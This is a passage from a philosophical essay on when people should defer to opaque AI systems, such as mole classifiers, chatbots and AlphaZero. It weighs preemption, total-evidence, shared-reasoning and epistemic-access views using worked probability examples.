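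Preemption has another drawback, which accuracy scores do not show. When the user and the system agree in the example above, they are right in 63 of 66 cases, or about 95%. When they disagree, the system is right in 79%. A user who disregards her own view will treat every answer as 90% likely to be right. If she would accept an irreversible treatment only on an answer that was at least 85% likely to be right, she will wrongly accept it in cases where she would have disagreed with the system. Even if she follows the system's verdict every time, her own opinion can help her judge how sure to be.

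### Which past cases count

All of this assumes that the 90% applies to the case at hand. A record covers some class of past cases, and any new case belongs to many classes. The patient's mole, for example, is also a mole on a forearm and a mole photographed under a bathroom lamp. A system that is right in 90% of cases overall might be right 95% of the time in nine-tenths of them and 45% of the time in the rest. If her mole is among the rest, a dermatologist who is right 70% of the time in such cases should trust his own judgement over the system's.

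Mishra advises using the narrowest class for which an accuracy figure exists, such as the system's accuracy for a particular disease rather than for all diseases. But narrower classes contain fewer cases, which makes their accuracy figures less certain. If a system was right about 9,000 of 10,000 moles, its true success rate on moles of that sort is probably between 89.4% and 90.6%. If it was right about 18 of 20 moles under a fingernail, the range is about 68% to 99%, so a user who is right about such moles 70% of the time can't be confident that the system is better.

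A narrow class of cases also helps only if it is defined by the features that make the system succeed or fail, and with an opaque system those features may be unknown. The language model Gemma misread a simple function because the function's inputs were named "max" and "min". Few testers would have thought to sort programs by the names of their inputs. Opacity therefore seems to matter even to someone who cares only about results, because it makes it hard to tell which results are relevant.

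Conditions can also change, and Durán concludes that a system may be reliable in one place and not in another. Durán's example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, though journalists reported that many of the claims for it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to what local doctors thought best.

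Deferring to a system can change the conditions that made it accurate. Durán also mentions a network that predicted the risks facing patients with pneumonia and rated those with asthma as low-risk. The prediction was statistically accurate, but it reflected the different care these patients received. If a hospital had deferred to the network and sent asthmatic patients home, it would have taken away the care that made the prediction true, and the network's excellent record would not have continued.

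Reliabilists have a reasonable answer to much of this. On their view, a sign that a case lies outside the range a system was tested on is a defeater, meaning a reason not to defer to the system in that case. Hospitals can also keep scoring a system after they install it and stop using it when its accuracy drops. Doctors have the same problem, since a dermatologist who trained in Oslo may do worse in Lagos and usually has no published figures for either city. The user's own judgement therefore isn't necessarily any better in cases the system's record doesn't cover.

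The answer works less well for the first patients after a change, because the warning comes from their outcomes. Mishra grants that an explanation could help here, since a doctor who sees that a model relied on something irrelevant has a reason to doubt its future accuracy. He adds that simple models tend to perform better on new data because they are simple, and that the explanation is only a by-product. Overall, he still holds that doctors can rely on opaque models without explanations.

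### The same mistake everywhere

A system's record shows how often it is right in individual cases, but not what happens when everyone uses it. Suppose that dermatologists each miss 10% of melanomas, independently of one another. If a patient with melanoma sees two of them, there is a 1% chance that both will miss it. If both instead repeat the verdict of one classifier that also misses 10%, the second opinion does not lower the chance of a miss, which stays at 10%.

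A group of weaker judges can be more accurate than a single stronger one. If five doctors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them is right about 94% of the time, which is better than a single system at 90%. The errors of doctors who learned from the same textbooks are not independent, so the real advantage is smaller. It could still make universal deference a bad policy, even when each patient, taken alone, does best to defer to the system.

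Detecting errors is also a problem. Ross points out that laypeople rely on agreement among experts who trained separately and used different methods. When every clinic consults the same classifier, their answers agree because they come from one source, so the agreement is no further evidence that the answers are right.

Ross proposes developing several opaque models with different designs and training data, and checking whether they converge. This is a good reply to the objection, since it preserves a diversity of judgements without requiring each patient to make one. But the models count as independent only if they fail on different cases. Two companies that train on photographs labelled by the same hospital may build very different networks that reproduce the same doctors' mistakes. Ross was also unsure whether enough varied models existed for this.

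### Who scored the record

A record of 90% means that 90% of the system's answers matched answers that somebody treated as correct. Mishra notes that the source of those reference answers varies from study to study, and that in one study of skin cancer other dermatologists labelled the images. If a system scored this way did better than dermatologists, its improvements would count as mistakes. Watson's results abroad are ambiguous for the same reason, because the local doctors' choices were used as the standard.

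The reliabilist can say that none of this requires a shared standard. On Durán's definition, the outputs must be mostly true, and whether they are true does not depend on what the developers or the patient believe. This is fairly convincing for a melanoma, since the cells are there regardless. It is less convincing for outputs whose meaning depends on a choice of definition, such as Durán's example of "health". A program might use a definition based on normal biological measurements, but a community that regards blood transfusion as harmful will count a member who has had one as unhealthy. A program with a flawless record of identifying healthy people by the first definition could therefore have a poor record by the community's.

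So the view still requires a shared standard for outcomes, though not shared standards of reasoning. The patient doesn't have to be able to state that standard herself, as long as whoever scored the record, or checked the scoring for her, used a test she would accept as measuring what she wants to know. The hospital algorithm had a good record of predicting costs, but it misled doctors who wanted to know how ill their patients were.

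A single accuracy figure also counts all mistakes equally. In a clinic where a tenth of the moles are cancerous, a program that labelled every mole "benign" would be right 90% of the time and would never find a cancer. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately would expose this failure, since the program's sensitivity would be zero. Even with both figures, the clinic would still have to decide how to weigh missed cancers against false alarms.

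## The view that an AI output is one reason among others

On the total evidence view, dermatologists who use a mole classifier should keep using their own judgement, even if their clinic knows exactly how often the classifier is right. When the classifier labels a mole malignant, a dermatologist has a strong reason to believe that it is, and he should weigh that reason together with whatever else he knows about the mole and the patient. Under preemption, he would let the classifier's output replace those other considerations.

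Philosophers developed the total evidence view for human authorities, and they disagree about whether it allows exceptions. Jäger and other moderates accept that someone with no idea about a question may let a highly reliable authority settle it. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, holds the stricter view that people should always treat an expert's word as evidence to weigh.

### Authorities as advisers

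Lackey compares experts with witnesses at a trial. The prosecution and the defence may each call an expert, and the jurors weigh what both say against the rest of the evidence. Neither expert's word settles the matter by itself.

Lackey's main complaint about preemption is that it leaves people unable to notice when an authority is wrong. She imagines a pastor who tells a member of his church that women are morally inferior to men. The claim is absurd given everything else the listener knows about men and women, but under preemption she is not allowed to use that knowledge. Lackey adds that someone who relied entirely on an authority and then lost faith in it would have little evidence left, because she had no reason to collect any. A dermatologist could end up in this position if his clinic withdrew a classifier that he had followed for five years.

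Lackey also thinks that good advisers explain themselves, listen and answer questions, and that laypeople can judge these qualities even when they can't judge who is right. Choosing a chatbot by these qualities is risky. Developers train chatbots partly on what raters prefer, so a patient and clear explanation may be weak evidence that the answer is correct.

Jäger emphasises that authorities can lack information that a less expert person has. He retells a story by the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński obeyed, but Jäger thinks the story suggests that Bocheński had good reasons that the instructor didn't know. Another of Jäger's objections, which goes back to *Epistemic Authority,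 Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), is that good teachers want pupils to see which of their reasons were bad, and why, rather than simply replace those reasons with the teacher's conclusion.

Jäger also reports an argument by Katherine Dormandy about cases in which a person and an authority agree. Let *a* be the fact that an authority believes a claim *p*, and let *r* be another reason to believe it. If *a* and *r* are logically independent and neither makes the other less likely, Dormandy argues, then

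P(*p* | *a* and *r*) > P(*p* | *a*).

Someone who discards *r* is therefore less confident than her evidence warrants. Preemptionists reply that keeping *r* counts it twice if the authority has already considered it. Jäger answers that "the authority believes *p* partly because of *r*" is a different reason from *r* itself, so the two might still add up. But showing that the reasons differ is not enough, because two different reasons can carry the same information. If the classifier rated a mole as risky because of its ragged border, the dermatologist adds very little by noticing the border too. Lackey allows for this in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), where she argues that people should neither always add their own reasons to an authority's nor always replace their own with the authority's.

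### Why AI might make preemption worse

Lange applies the total evidence view to AI. He argues that three standard objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is a machine.

One objection to preemption is that authorities overlook things, and people are less likely to suspect this of a system with an impressive record than of a human expert. Another objection, which Lange takes from Lackey, is that preemption traps people in irrational communities. Someone raised among white supremacists will sincerely judge that white supremacists are her best guides. Lange thinks AI systems can entrench people more subtly, by shaping what they see and believe without their noticing. He adds that these systems lack the hesitation and self-doubt that help people recognise when an expert is struggling.

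His third objection is that preemption detaches a belief from good reasons the person already had. This is worse with an opaque system, because a doctor who replaces his own medical reasoning with an unexplained diagnosis has no medical reasons for it, only the fact that the system gave it.

This last objection seems right about doctors, though a patient who knows nothing about moles has little to lose. The objection about irrational communities is weaker. Jäger points out that it works only if people become authorities because others think they are. Lange adopts Jäger's definition, which requires real superiority, so a system that spreads nonsense was never an authority and preemption never applied to it. People will still mistake such systems for authorities, but weighing may not help them, because someone who gets all her information from a corrupt system will be weighing its latest output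 against its earlier ones.

Lange's point about missing signs of failure also fits some systems better than others. Chatbot answers often contain expressions of doubt, and a classifier's report of a 52% chance of cancer indicates considerable uncertainty. The harder problem is that these signs may not appear when the system is likely to be wrong.

### Lange's rule

Under Lange's rule, a user defers to a recognised artificial authority by default. She withholds or revisits her deference if any of four conditions holds:

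1. **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the domain in which testers validated the system.
2. **Reliability undermining:** evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
4. **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange thinks few current systems will easily qualify as authorities. They would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks, and a way for users to tell when one of the conditions holds. Narrow medical imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation come closest.

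The rule is closer to preemption than Lange's description suggests. When none of the conditions holds, the user defers, and her own opinion doesn't affect the verdict. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* defends a form of preemption that also has exceptions. On his account, an expert's judgement screens off only the layperson's reasons that belong to the expert's field. As Jäger summarises it, the layperson may still reject a claim because other authorities disagree, because it contains a logical mistake, or because it has false implications in another discipline.

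Grundmann could therefore accept most of Lange's rule. They disagree mainly about novel evidence, because Grundmann holds that experts have typically considered all the relevant evidence, including the layperson's. This assumption is fair for a dermatologist who has examined and questioned the patient, but not for a classifier that received a single photograph.

When two authorities conflict, the rule requires the user to reconsider but doesn't specify whom to believe. Suppose two systems each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, with independent errors. They will disagree on 18 questions in 100, and each will be correct on nine of those. A user whose own independent judgement is right 70% of the time can settle 12 or 13 of the 18 correctly. If she has discarded her own view, she can only toss a coin, and will get nine right on average.

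### When overriding the system pays

Preemptionists object that weighing an authority's view against one's own brings back the weaker judge's errors. Raz, whom Lackey quotes, points out that someone who only gives an authority extra weight still errs as often as before in the cases where she continues to disagree with it. Raz assumes that she has no other relevant information.

This is a good argument against weighing reasons badly. In the earlier example, where the user is right 70% of the time and the system 90%, anyone who weighs the two judgements correctly will side with the system whenever they disagree. Lackey makes the related point that a person could keep her own reasons but give an authority's word so much weight that it always outweighs them. That person would be right exactly as often as a preemptionist.

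To do better than the system, the user needs cases in which she is the better judge. Suppose she is right 70% of the time overall but 95% of the time on a particular fifth of cases, while the system is right 90% of the time throughout. If she can pick out that fifth and overrides the system only there, her accuracy is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 95% = 91%.

If she overrides it on a fifth chosen at random, her accuracy is

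0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%.

She gains one percentage point if she selects the cases to override perfectly, and loses four if she selects them at random. Outside her strong fifth she is right only about 64% of the time, so she breaks even only if at least 84% of the cases she overrides come from that fifth. The total evidence view therefore depends on people knowing when their own evidence is good. A dermatologist who is excellent at recognising one kind of melanoma gains nothing from weighing his own judgement against the AI's output if he feels equally sure about all the other kinds.

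Lackey proposes several policies that she thinks would work better than always deferring, such as following an authority unless one is certain that it is wrong, or unless one knows that it is. The knowledge policy can't fail, but only because nobody can know something false. A mistaken certainty may feel just like knowledge. The certainty policy works only if users are right more often than the system in the cases where they are certain it is wrong.

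Preemptionists doubt that people are so disciplined. Zagzebski cites experiments in which subjects predict whether a light will flash red or green. If it flashes green 75% of the time, rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green only about 75% of the time, so if their choices are unrelated to what comes next, they are right 62.5% of the time. Lackey also quotes Paulina Sliwa's observation that someone who fears her moral judgement is biased has no guarantee that further deliberation will be less biased. Similarly, a dermatologist who trained mostly on pale skin may misjudge a mole on dark skin, and then misjudge how far to trust his own assessment.

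The gains can be larger if the user knows where the system is weak, and this knowledge may help more than great skill at tasks the system already does well. In the earlier example, the system is right 90% of the time overall but only 45% of the time in its weakest tenth of cases. A user who can recognise those cases, and is right in 70% of them, raises overall accuracy to 92.5% by overriding the system there.

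### Knowing what the system has considered

Lange's fourth condition is the hardest to apply to an opaque system, because the user has to judge what the system took into account. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives a precise account of what she should do if she can. His example is a weather forecaster who thinks rain is only 5% likely, unaware that the listener has been secretly seeding the clouds. The listener should believe what the forecaster would believe if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls this treating the forecaster as a "guru". If *P* is the listener's probability function, *P*′ is the forecaster's, and *X* is the extra information, then for any claim *H*,

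*P*(*H* | the forecaster has *P*′) = *P*′(*H* | *X*).

A forecaster can answer that question if somebody tells her about the clouds. A classifier that accepts only photographs cannot, so the user has to make the adjustment herself. Suppose it gives a mole a 12% chance of being cancerous, and the patient knows that the mole has doubled in size since the spring. If such growth is three times as common among cancers as among harmless moles with similar photographs, the chance rises to

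(0.12 × 3) / (0.12 × 3 + 0.88) ≈ 29%.

That is enough to take the mole past a 20% threshold for removal.

The ratio has to come from moles with similar photographs because the 12% may already reflect some of the growth. The classifier wasn't told about the growth, but fast-growing moles may look different, and the network may have learned to respond to that difference. If so, multiplying by the ratio for moles in general would count part of the growth twice. The patient can't tell from the screen how much to adjust. Researchers could find out without examining the network's inner workings, by comparing how often moles with the same score are cancerous when they have grown and when they haven't. The fourth condition is therefore usable with an opaque system, but often only if someone has published such a comparison.

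With a chatbot, the user can follow Lange's suggestion and prompt it again with the new evidence, but the second answer is hard to interpret. Young's experiments showed that even a hint can change a model's answer, so a change doesn't prove that the evidence justified it. If the answer stays the same, the model may have already allowed for the growth or may have ignored it. A user could learn a little more by starting a new conversation, describing the same mole as unchanged for ten years, and comparing the answers.

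### Second opinions and epistemic heed

Some proposals aim to preserve human judgement without leaving all the weighing to one person. Kempt and Nagel, whom Lange cites, argue for getting a second opinion from another human when an AI system and a human expert disagree.

Whether a second opinion improves accuracy depends on who gives it and how much it counts. The 70% doctor and the 90% system from the earlier example disagree in 34 cases out of 100 and are both right in 63. If the clinic always follows a second doctor when they disagree, and that doctor is right in a share *q* of those cases, the clinic is right in 63 + 34*q* cases. An independent second doctor who is right 90% of the time brings the total to about 94, but one who is right 70% of the time brings it to only about 87. To do better than following the system throughout, the second doctor has to be right in more than 79% of the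 disagreements. The system's answer is still about 62% likely to be right when two independent 70% doctors both reject it, so a clinic should not simply let the majority decide.

Other philosophers have proposed a principle of "epistemic heed" for dealing with a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds people in nearly every intellectual field. The principle is that people should reason for themselves as far as they can while heeding the system's output. They would work out their own answer, try to understand the system's reasoning, compare the two, and tend to follow the system where it is clearly superior.

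The case for thinking first rests here on an Aristotelian idea that exercising reason is part of living well, so it holds even if people never correct the system. It is therefore more secure than an argument from accuracy, but less relevant to a patient who just wants the right diagnosis. The principle is also hard to follow when the system is opaque, since the user may have no reasoning to examine.

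## The view that deference needs shared standards of reasoning

A user can follow a system's recommendation even when she has no reasoning to examine. On a more demanding view, she should follow it only if she or someone acting for her shares the system's standards of reasoning. One of them would need to be able to examine its grounds for classifying a mole as malignant, for example, and recognise them as good.

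The argument for this view runs as follows:

1. It is rational to defer to a source only if one has reason to think that the source will be right about the question at hand.
2. "Right" has to mean right by a standard that one has reason to accept.
3. A record on old cases supports trust in a new one only if the source responds to the same things that make an answer right by that standard.
4. With an opaque system, nobody can tell whether it does.
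5. So nobody can rationally defer to an opaque system on its record alone.

The dispute is about what a proven record shows. People who think such a record is enough can accept the first two premises. They would agree, for instance, that a hospital algorithm's success in predicting costs was no reason to believe what it implied about illness.

Suppose a mole classifier was right about 90% of several thousand photographs taken in clinics. It may have learned what melanomas look like. It may instead have learned that clinics photograph suspicious moles under a brighter lamp. If the lamp predicts cancer as well as the mole does, both explanations fit the record equally well, and ten thousand more clinic photographs would not favour either. Now a patient takes a photograph at home. Say the classifier will be right about 90% of home photographs if it responds to moles, and 50% if it responds to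 lamps. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that it responds to moles should expect an accuracy of

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%,

however long the clinic record becomes.

Records do have this weakness, but the premise about them is too strong. When a dog trained to find explosives responds to a smell its handler can't perceive, the handler is still right to evacuate the building. He needs only a reason to think the smell will continue to accompany explosives. Similarly, the patient needs a reason to think whatever the classifier responds to will continue to accompany cancer.

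Knowing how the classifier reasons would provide that reason, but so would a test on home photographs. A score of 18 out of 20 would be about 1,570 times as likely if the classifier responds to moles as if it responds to lamps. It is harder to know that home photographs are what to test. A dermatologist who could see that the classifier relied on lighting would know this immediately, while a tester who sees only labels has to guess. So the premise that nobody can tell what an opaque system responds to is also too strong, though finding out may take luck.

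### Catching a bad inference before the results arrive

A second argument for shared standards is that they let people catch mistakes before the outcome is known. Lange points out that people can question a human expert's reliability because of incoherence, logical errors or departures from the methods of the field. Suppose a dermatologist tells a colleague that a mole is harmless because it looks the same in two photographs, and the colleague notices that both carry the same date. The colleague can object before anyone is harmed. If a classifier returns only the word "benign", the colleague has no reasoning to check.

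It can take a long time to learn whether a label was right. A wrong label of "malignant" is discovered within weeks, when a pathologist examines the mole, but a wrong label of "benign" may not be discovered until the cancer has grown. If a clinic sends home 40 patients a week with a "benign" label and takes a year to learn which labels were wrong, it will have sent home about 2,000 more before it has the first week's results.

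This seems to be the best reason to want shared standards, and it holds even if track records are worth something. A system could be right 95% of the time and still make mistakes that a competent person would have caught. But colleagues can only catch mistakes that violate their shared standards. If every dermatologist in a city learned the same false rule about moles on the scalp, none of them would object when another applied it.

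A chatbot that writes out its reasoning gives people more to object to than a classifier does. But that reasoning may not be what produced the answer, so it is more useful for raising doubts than for settling them. An obvious arithmetic mistake is a good reason to distrust the conclusion, while a flawless derivation is some evidence that the conclusion follows but weaker evidence that the system will reason as well next time.

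### Millgram's logical aliens

The idea that reasoning standards can separate people from the sources they need predates current AI. Elijah Millgram developed it in *The Great Endarkenment* (2015), a book about the specialisation of human knowledge. Nguyen sets out Millgram's argument and replies to it in *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy*.

Millgram thinks that academic and technical fields differ in what they count as a good argument, as well as in their facts and jargon. An expert in one field therefore can't judge the arguments of another, and may not even be able to tell its real experts from fake ones. Yet practical decisions depend on several fields at once. An argument about how to shield a nuclear reactor might start with premises in particle physics, proceed through inferences in chemistry, and end with a conclusion in nuclear engineering, so nobody can assess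 all of it.

Millgram calls people with different standards of argument "logical aliens". If someone hands part of her thinking to a person who reasons as she would, the result is in a sense still her own. A logical alien's result will normally not meet standards she accepts, and she might well think the alien's standards wrong-headed if she knew them.

Millgram also worries about defeaters, which are conditions under which an argument fails. Every argument has them, and specialists know the ones that apply in their own field. Nguyen gives the example of a physical therapist who recommends an exercise for stiff shoulders. It helps the patient, who teaches it to friends. But the exercise works only for stiffness from hunching over a laptop, not from a car accident, and it makes a rare kind of nerve problem worse. The patient has received a correct argument from a real expert and still misapplies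 it. Millgram concludes that people's confidence in an argument should not exceed their ability to catch its problems.

An opaque AI system looks like an extreme case of a logical alien. A chemist who wants to understand how physicists argue can study physics for some years, but there is no comparable training in how a particular classifier reaches its labels. However, Millgram's argument also counts against relying on human specialists, as when an engineer uses a physicist's result. If the argument is correct, a prohibition on deferring to AI would be a small part of a much broader prohibition on deference.

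### Why people might want a source that thinks differently

Nguyen accepts Millgram's picture of closed fields for the sake of argument, but doubts that a source has to reason as its user would, which Nguyen calls the "proxy requirement". Nguyen gives an accountant as a counterexample. Nguyen is bad at accounting, and trusts the accountant precisely because the accountant thinks differently. Different subjects may need different kinds of thinking, so a person who relied only on minds like her own would make more mistakes.

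A layperson would still need some way to choose whom to trust. Nguyen suggests "litmus tests", signs of success that an outsider can recognise. For example, anyone can test a self-proclaimed axe-thrower by handing them an axe and pointing to a target. A layperson can't assess the work of one aeronautical engineer, but she can see that planes seldom fall out of the sky, which gives her a reason to trust the field and its ways of certifying people. Trust can also pass between fields that overlap, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls "indirect calibration". Nuclear engineering has a clear litmus test and depends on theoretical physics, so its success is a reason to trust the physicists as well.

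Nguyen then distinguishes three kinds of intellectual autonomy. People have direct autonomy when they understand the reasons for a belief themselves. They have delegational autonomy when, for reasons of their own, they trust someone whose abilities they can't understand. They have management autonomy when they leave the inner workings of each field to its specialists but keep control of how the fields fit together. These kinds can conflict, because trying to understand every step leaves people less time to survey the whole and limits them to sources they can understand.

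More openness can make errors more likely. Nguyen imagines a scientist who develops a better blood test for dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. If the scientist published every detail, researchers in other fields could run the test themselves, but they would not know all the ways it can go wrong. Alternatively, a laboratory could run the test for them, giving meticulous instructions for collecting blood and attaching a list of qualifications to each result. The researchers would then have to watch for defeaters at only two points, when they supply the blood and when they receive the result. Nguyen says this would reduce the problem but not remove it.

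The example shows that someone can rationally use a result without sharing the standards of reasoning behind it. It gives weaker support for deferring to opaque AI. Nguyen's dopamine laboratory is a black box to outsiders, but its instructions and warnings are trustworthy because the people who work there understand the test. A classifier's developers can specify the lighting and resolution a photograph needs, but they may not know which of its other features could cause errors.

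### Reflective and merely reliable justification

In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) also makes the user's trust depend on what other people understand. Hila distinguishes reflective justification, in which a person grasps why a claim is true, from reliabilist justification, in which the claim comes from a source that is usually right. Hila thinks reliable sources are a good way to pass on knowledge, but only reflective justification produces it.

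A person who lacks the reasons for a claim should consistently assess how reliable her sources are, and in areas where she is competent she has a duty both to know the reasons and to assess her sources. On this account, a patient may accept a chatbot's statement about a drug because the chatbot is reliable, but a pharmacist should know why the statement is true. Hila holds that language models reliably transmit information whose basis people had already established through reflection. If pharmacists stopped learning the reasons because the chatbot was usually right, fewer people would have the understanding that had made it reliable.

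Hila's account of language models fits some tasks better than others. When a chatbot gives the standard dose of an antibiotic, it repeats something pharmacologists established and could defend. But a model that learned mathematics by having a program check its answers can reach a new solution, one that may not derive from any person's understanding. If reliable sources must always trace back to someone who understands, we could not rely on such a solution until a person understood it, even if it passed every test.

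The warning about lost understanding is a prediction, since Hila gives a theoretical argument without data on whether pharmacists or anyone else have stopped learning reasons. It also concerns what would happen if many people deferred, so one patient might be rational in relying on a chatbot even if a profession that did the same would gradually lose its competence.

### Epistemic access

In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) argue that reliance on a generated answer is warranted only if the user has "epistemic access" to it. This means that when she uses the answer, she can in practice verify that the evidence supports the claim, see why the system selected that evidence, and challenge the answer if something is wrong. On their account, the system must also communicate its limits and treat its users as people whose knowledge counts. Doing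 well on one of these three conditions can't make up for failing another.

Their example of failed access is legal research software that attaches sources to its answers. They cite a study by Magesh and colleagues, who tested products from LexisNexis, Westlaw and Practical Law and found that they hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries. Some of these responses cited real cases that did not support the claim. A lawyer can quickly discover that a case doesn't exist, but to discover that a real case has been misused, she has to read it, work out whether the passage is part of the ruling or a remark with no binding force, and check that later decisions have not overturned it.

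Checking whether the linked case supports the software's sentence takes legal training, so the link gives a lawyer much more epistemic access than it gives her client. Epistemic access therefore depends on shared standards of reasoning, though in a looser sense than the numbered argument might suggest. The case must support the sentence by the standards lawyers use, but the lawyer doesn't need to know how the software found the case or composed the sentence. An answer can be justifiable by those standards even if the system reached it by a process no lawyer would recognise.

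One difficulty is that a lawyer who reads every case is checking the answers and no longer deferring to them. What access gives her is the option to check a few and decide how far to rely on the rest. If 17% of answers are faulty, and the faults are independent, a careful look at ten answers has about an 84% chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.84.

The products have probably changed since the study, but the calculation also shows that finding no errors in a spot check proves little. A lawyer who sees ten good answers in a row could easily be using software that is wrong one time in twenty.

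Karnatak and colleagues focus mainly on professional work with serious consequences. They accept that commercial secrecy will sometimes prevent full access, and say that developers should then provide alternatives such as independent audits, ways to contest an answer, or summaries of the evidence. An audit shifts the inspection from the user to someone else, which seems hard to avoid because most people who depend on a legal or medical answer can't evaluate its basis, however clearly it is presented.

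### The dispute over double standards

Patients don't share their doctors' standards of reasoning. They are usually in the position of Hardwig's layperson, who can't follow how the evidence supports the expert's claim. If deference required shared standards, most people would be irrational to accept a diagnosis, which is hard to believe. So anyone who demands shared standards from AI but not from doctors seems to apply a double standard.

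John Zerilli and colleagues pressed this objection in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). People can't inspect one another's brains, and they accept explanations from judges and doctors that may leave out the real reasons for a decision. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that bias is unique to machines, so they think it can't by itself justify demanding more transparency from AI. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that a double standard is justified in some situations, including decisions in automated transport.

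There is good reason to agree at least partly with Günther and Kasirzadeh, because people can know far more about how one source fails than another, even when both are equally opaque. Most patients know that a tired doctor may overlook something and that a doctor paid per operation may recommend too many. They know this from a lifetime among people, without understanding how brains work. Nobody has comparable experience of a new classifier. An opaque machine may also be prejudiced in ways that people who know how to look for human prejudice would miss. This justifies asking for more evidence about the machine, although the evidence could come from tests and need not explain how it reasons.

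Ross thinks participants in the dispute compare AI with the wrong people. She compares it with a highly trained expert rather than asking whether it should be more transparent than an ordinary human reasoner. Her comparison supports the objection by showing how normal one-sided understanding is. It also suggests an answer, because another dermatologist can follow a dermatologist's reasoning even when the patient may not be able to.

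### The weaker version: someone competent must share the standard

The answer leads to a weaker thesis, that a person may defer to a source if someone competent, on whom she has reason to rely, shares the source's standards of reasoning and could use them to find fault with it. The patient meets this condition whenever she sees a doctor whose colleagues could review the diagnosis. They rarely do, but the possibility of review gives the doctor a reason to be careful and the profession a way to identify careless doctors. The framework that Lange thinks human experts share makes such review possible.

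The weaker thesis keeps the argument about catching errors early and drops the implausible demand on patients. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) describe a case that shows why doctors would want what the thesis requires. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department short of breath, and a scan shows a small blood clot in the lung. The patient also has chronic kidney disease and a history of internal bleeding. An imaginary AI system, which performs about as well as human clinicians and has been in use for more than five years, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor, Parker, prefers to give no treatment and watch the patient closely. The research is mixed, and clinical guidelines don't settle the question.

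If a colleague had recommended the full dose, Parker could ask why. The colleague might not have heard about the earlier bleeding, might doubt the studies suggesting that small clots can go untreated, or might fear a fatal clot more than a serious bleed. Each answer calls for a different response, and only the first would give Parker an easy reason to set the recommendation aside. If a system returns only "full dose", Parker has to guess which kind of disagreement this is. Pozzi and colleagues argue that doctors should identify the kind of disagreement they face before deciding whether to defer, overrule or ask someone else. Hendrik Kempt, Jan-Christoph Heilinger and Saskia Nagel have similarly tried to specify when a doctor's conflict with a diagnostic system counts as a "meaningful disagreement".

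Some writers think AI inherits the necessary standards from the doctors whose opinions it was trained on. Pozzi and colleagues quote Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens, who consider a dermatologist and an algorithm that reach different diagnoses with similar confidence. Grote and Berens say deferring would seem reasonable, since the algorithm's developers probably trained and validated it on the opinions of several expert clinicians. But training on those opinions gives the algorithm the clinicians' conclusions without their reasons. The algorithm might match their diagnoses on 95 photographs in 100 by using features that none of them would accept as evidence. Grote and Berens acknowledge that the dermatologist will struggle to know how much weight to give the output without more information about how the algorithm produced it.

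The weaker thesis is therefore still hard for an opaque system to satisfy, because even the system's developers may not be able to follow it. Inkeri Koskinen raises this problem for science, arguing that on the best current account of trust in science, scientists must be able to take responsibility for what they rely on, and that nobody can do so fully with opaque AI. Peters replies that her argument depends on internalist assumptions, roughly that whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the people who hold it or vouch for it. Without those assumptions, Peters thinks, the same account can accommodate AI-based science.

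What the weaker thesis requires depends on what the competent person has to share. If Peters is right, she could need to share only a test of correct results and run it well, and the thesis then requires little more than a proven record backed by good institutions. If she must recognise the system's grounds as good, the thesis remains distinctive but rules out many systems whose results are excellent.

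Shared standards can also be bad. Astrologers can correct one another's charts, and a skilled astrologer can spot a beginner's bad inference. Nguyen makes the same point using the example of experts whom Scientology has selected and licensed. A competent community has to show at some point that its standards lead to results that an outsider has reason to accept. So even someone who insists on shared reasoning needs litmus tests, or something like them, to decide whose reasoning is worth sharing.

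### AlphaZero

In chess, an AI program's reasoning was unfamiliar but its results were easy to judge. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned the game by playing against itself. It became stronger than any human player, and some of its moves surprised grandmasters because they went against accepted principles.

A club player who wanted the best move in a difficult position would have been sensible to accept AlphaZero's, although she shared none of its chess concepts. This is a counterexample to the strong thesis. It also counts against the weaker thesis if the competent person has to share the system's reasoning, because at first no grandmaster could share the reasoning behind some of the moves. But the grandmasters and AlphaZero had the same winning condition, checkmate, and that was enough to establish that the moves were good.

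Defenders of shared reasoning can fairly answer that chess is an unusually favourable example for their opponents. The rules determine who has won, games finish within hours, and a program can play millions of them. Every game also uses the same board and pieces, so new cases differ from old ones much less than photographs from a patient's phone differ from those taken in a clinic. Where results are slow, disputed or drawn from changing conditions, a competent person who can follow the reasoning can contribute much more.

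In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero's network and chose chess positions that illustrated them. Four leading grandmasters tried to find the best moves, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then attempted new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. With so few players, practice might explain some of the improvement, but the result suggests that the grandmasters could learn at least part of AlphaZero's unfamiliar reasoning.

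AlphaZero's victories gave the grandmasters reason to study its strange moves before they shared its standards. If people could rely on a system only after someone shared its standards, they would have less reason to learn new standards from it. A dermatologist might similarly learn a previously unknown sign of melanoma from a classifier, though she would need biopsies to establish that the sign was worth learning.

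## The view that deference needs agreement on which errors matter most

One view is that people should defer to a source only if it, or whoever is responsible for it, weighs possible mistakes roughly as they would. Chess players agree on what counts as winning, so AlphaZero's results were enough to show that its moves were good. A patient and her clinic may also agree that a biopsy decides whether a mole is cancerous, but disagree about how bad it would be to miss a cancer or to operate unnecessarily.

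### Inductive risk

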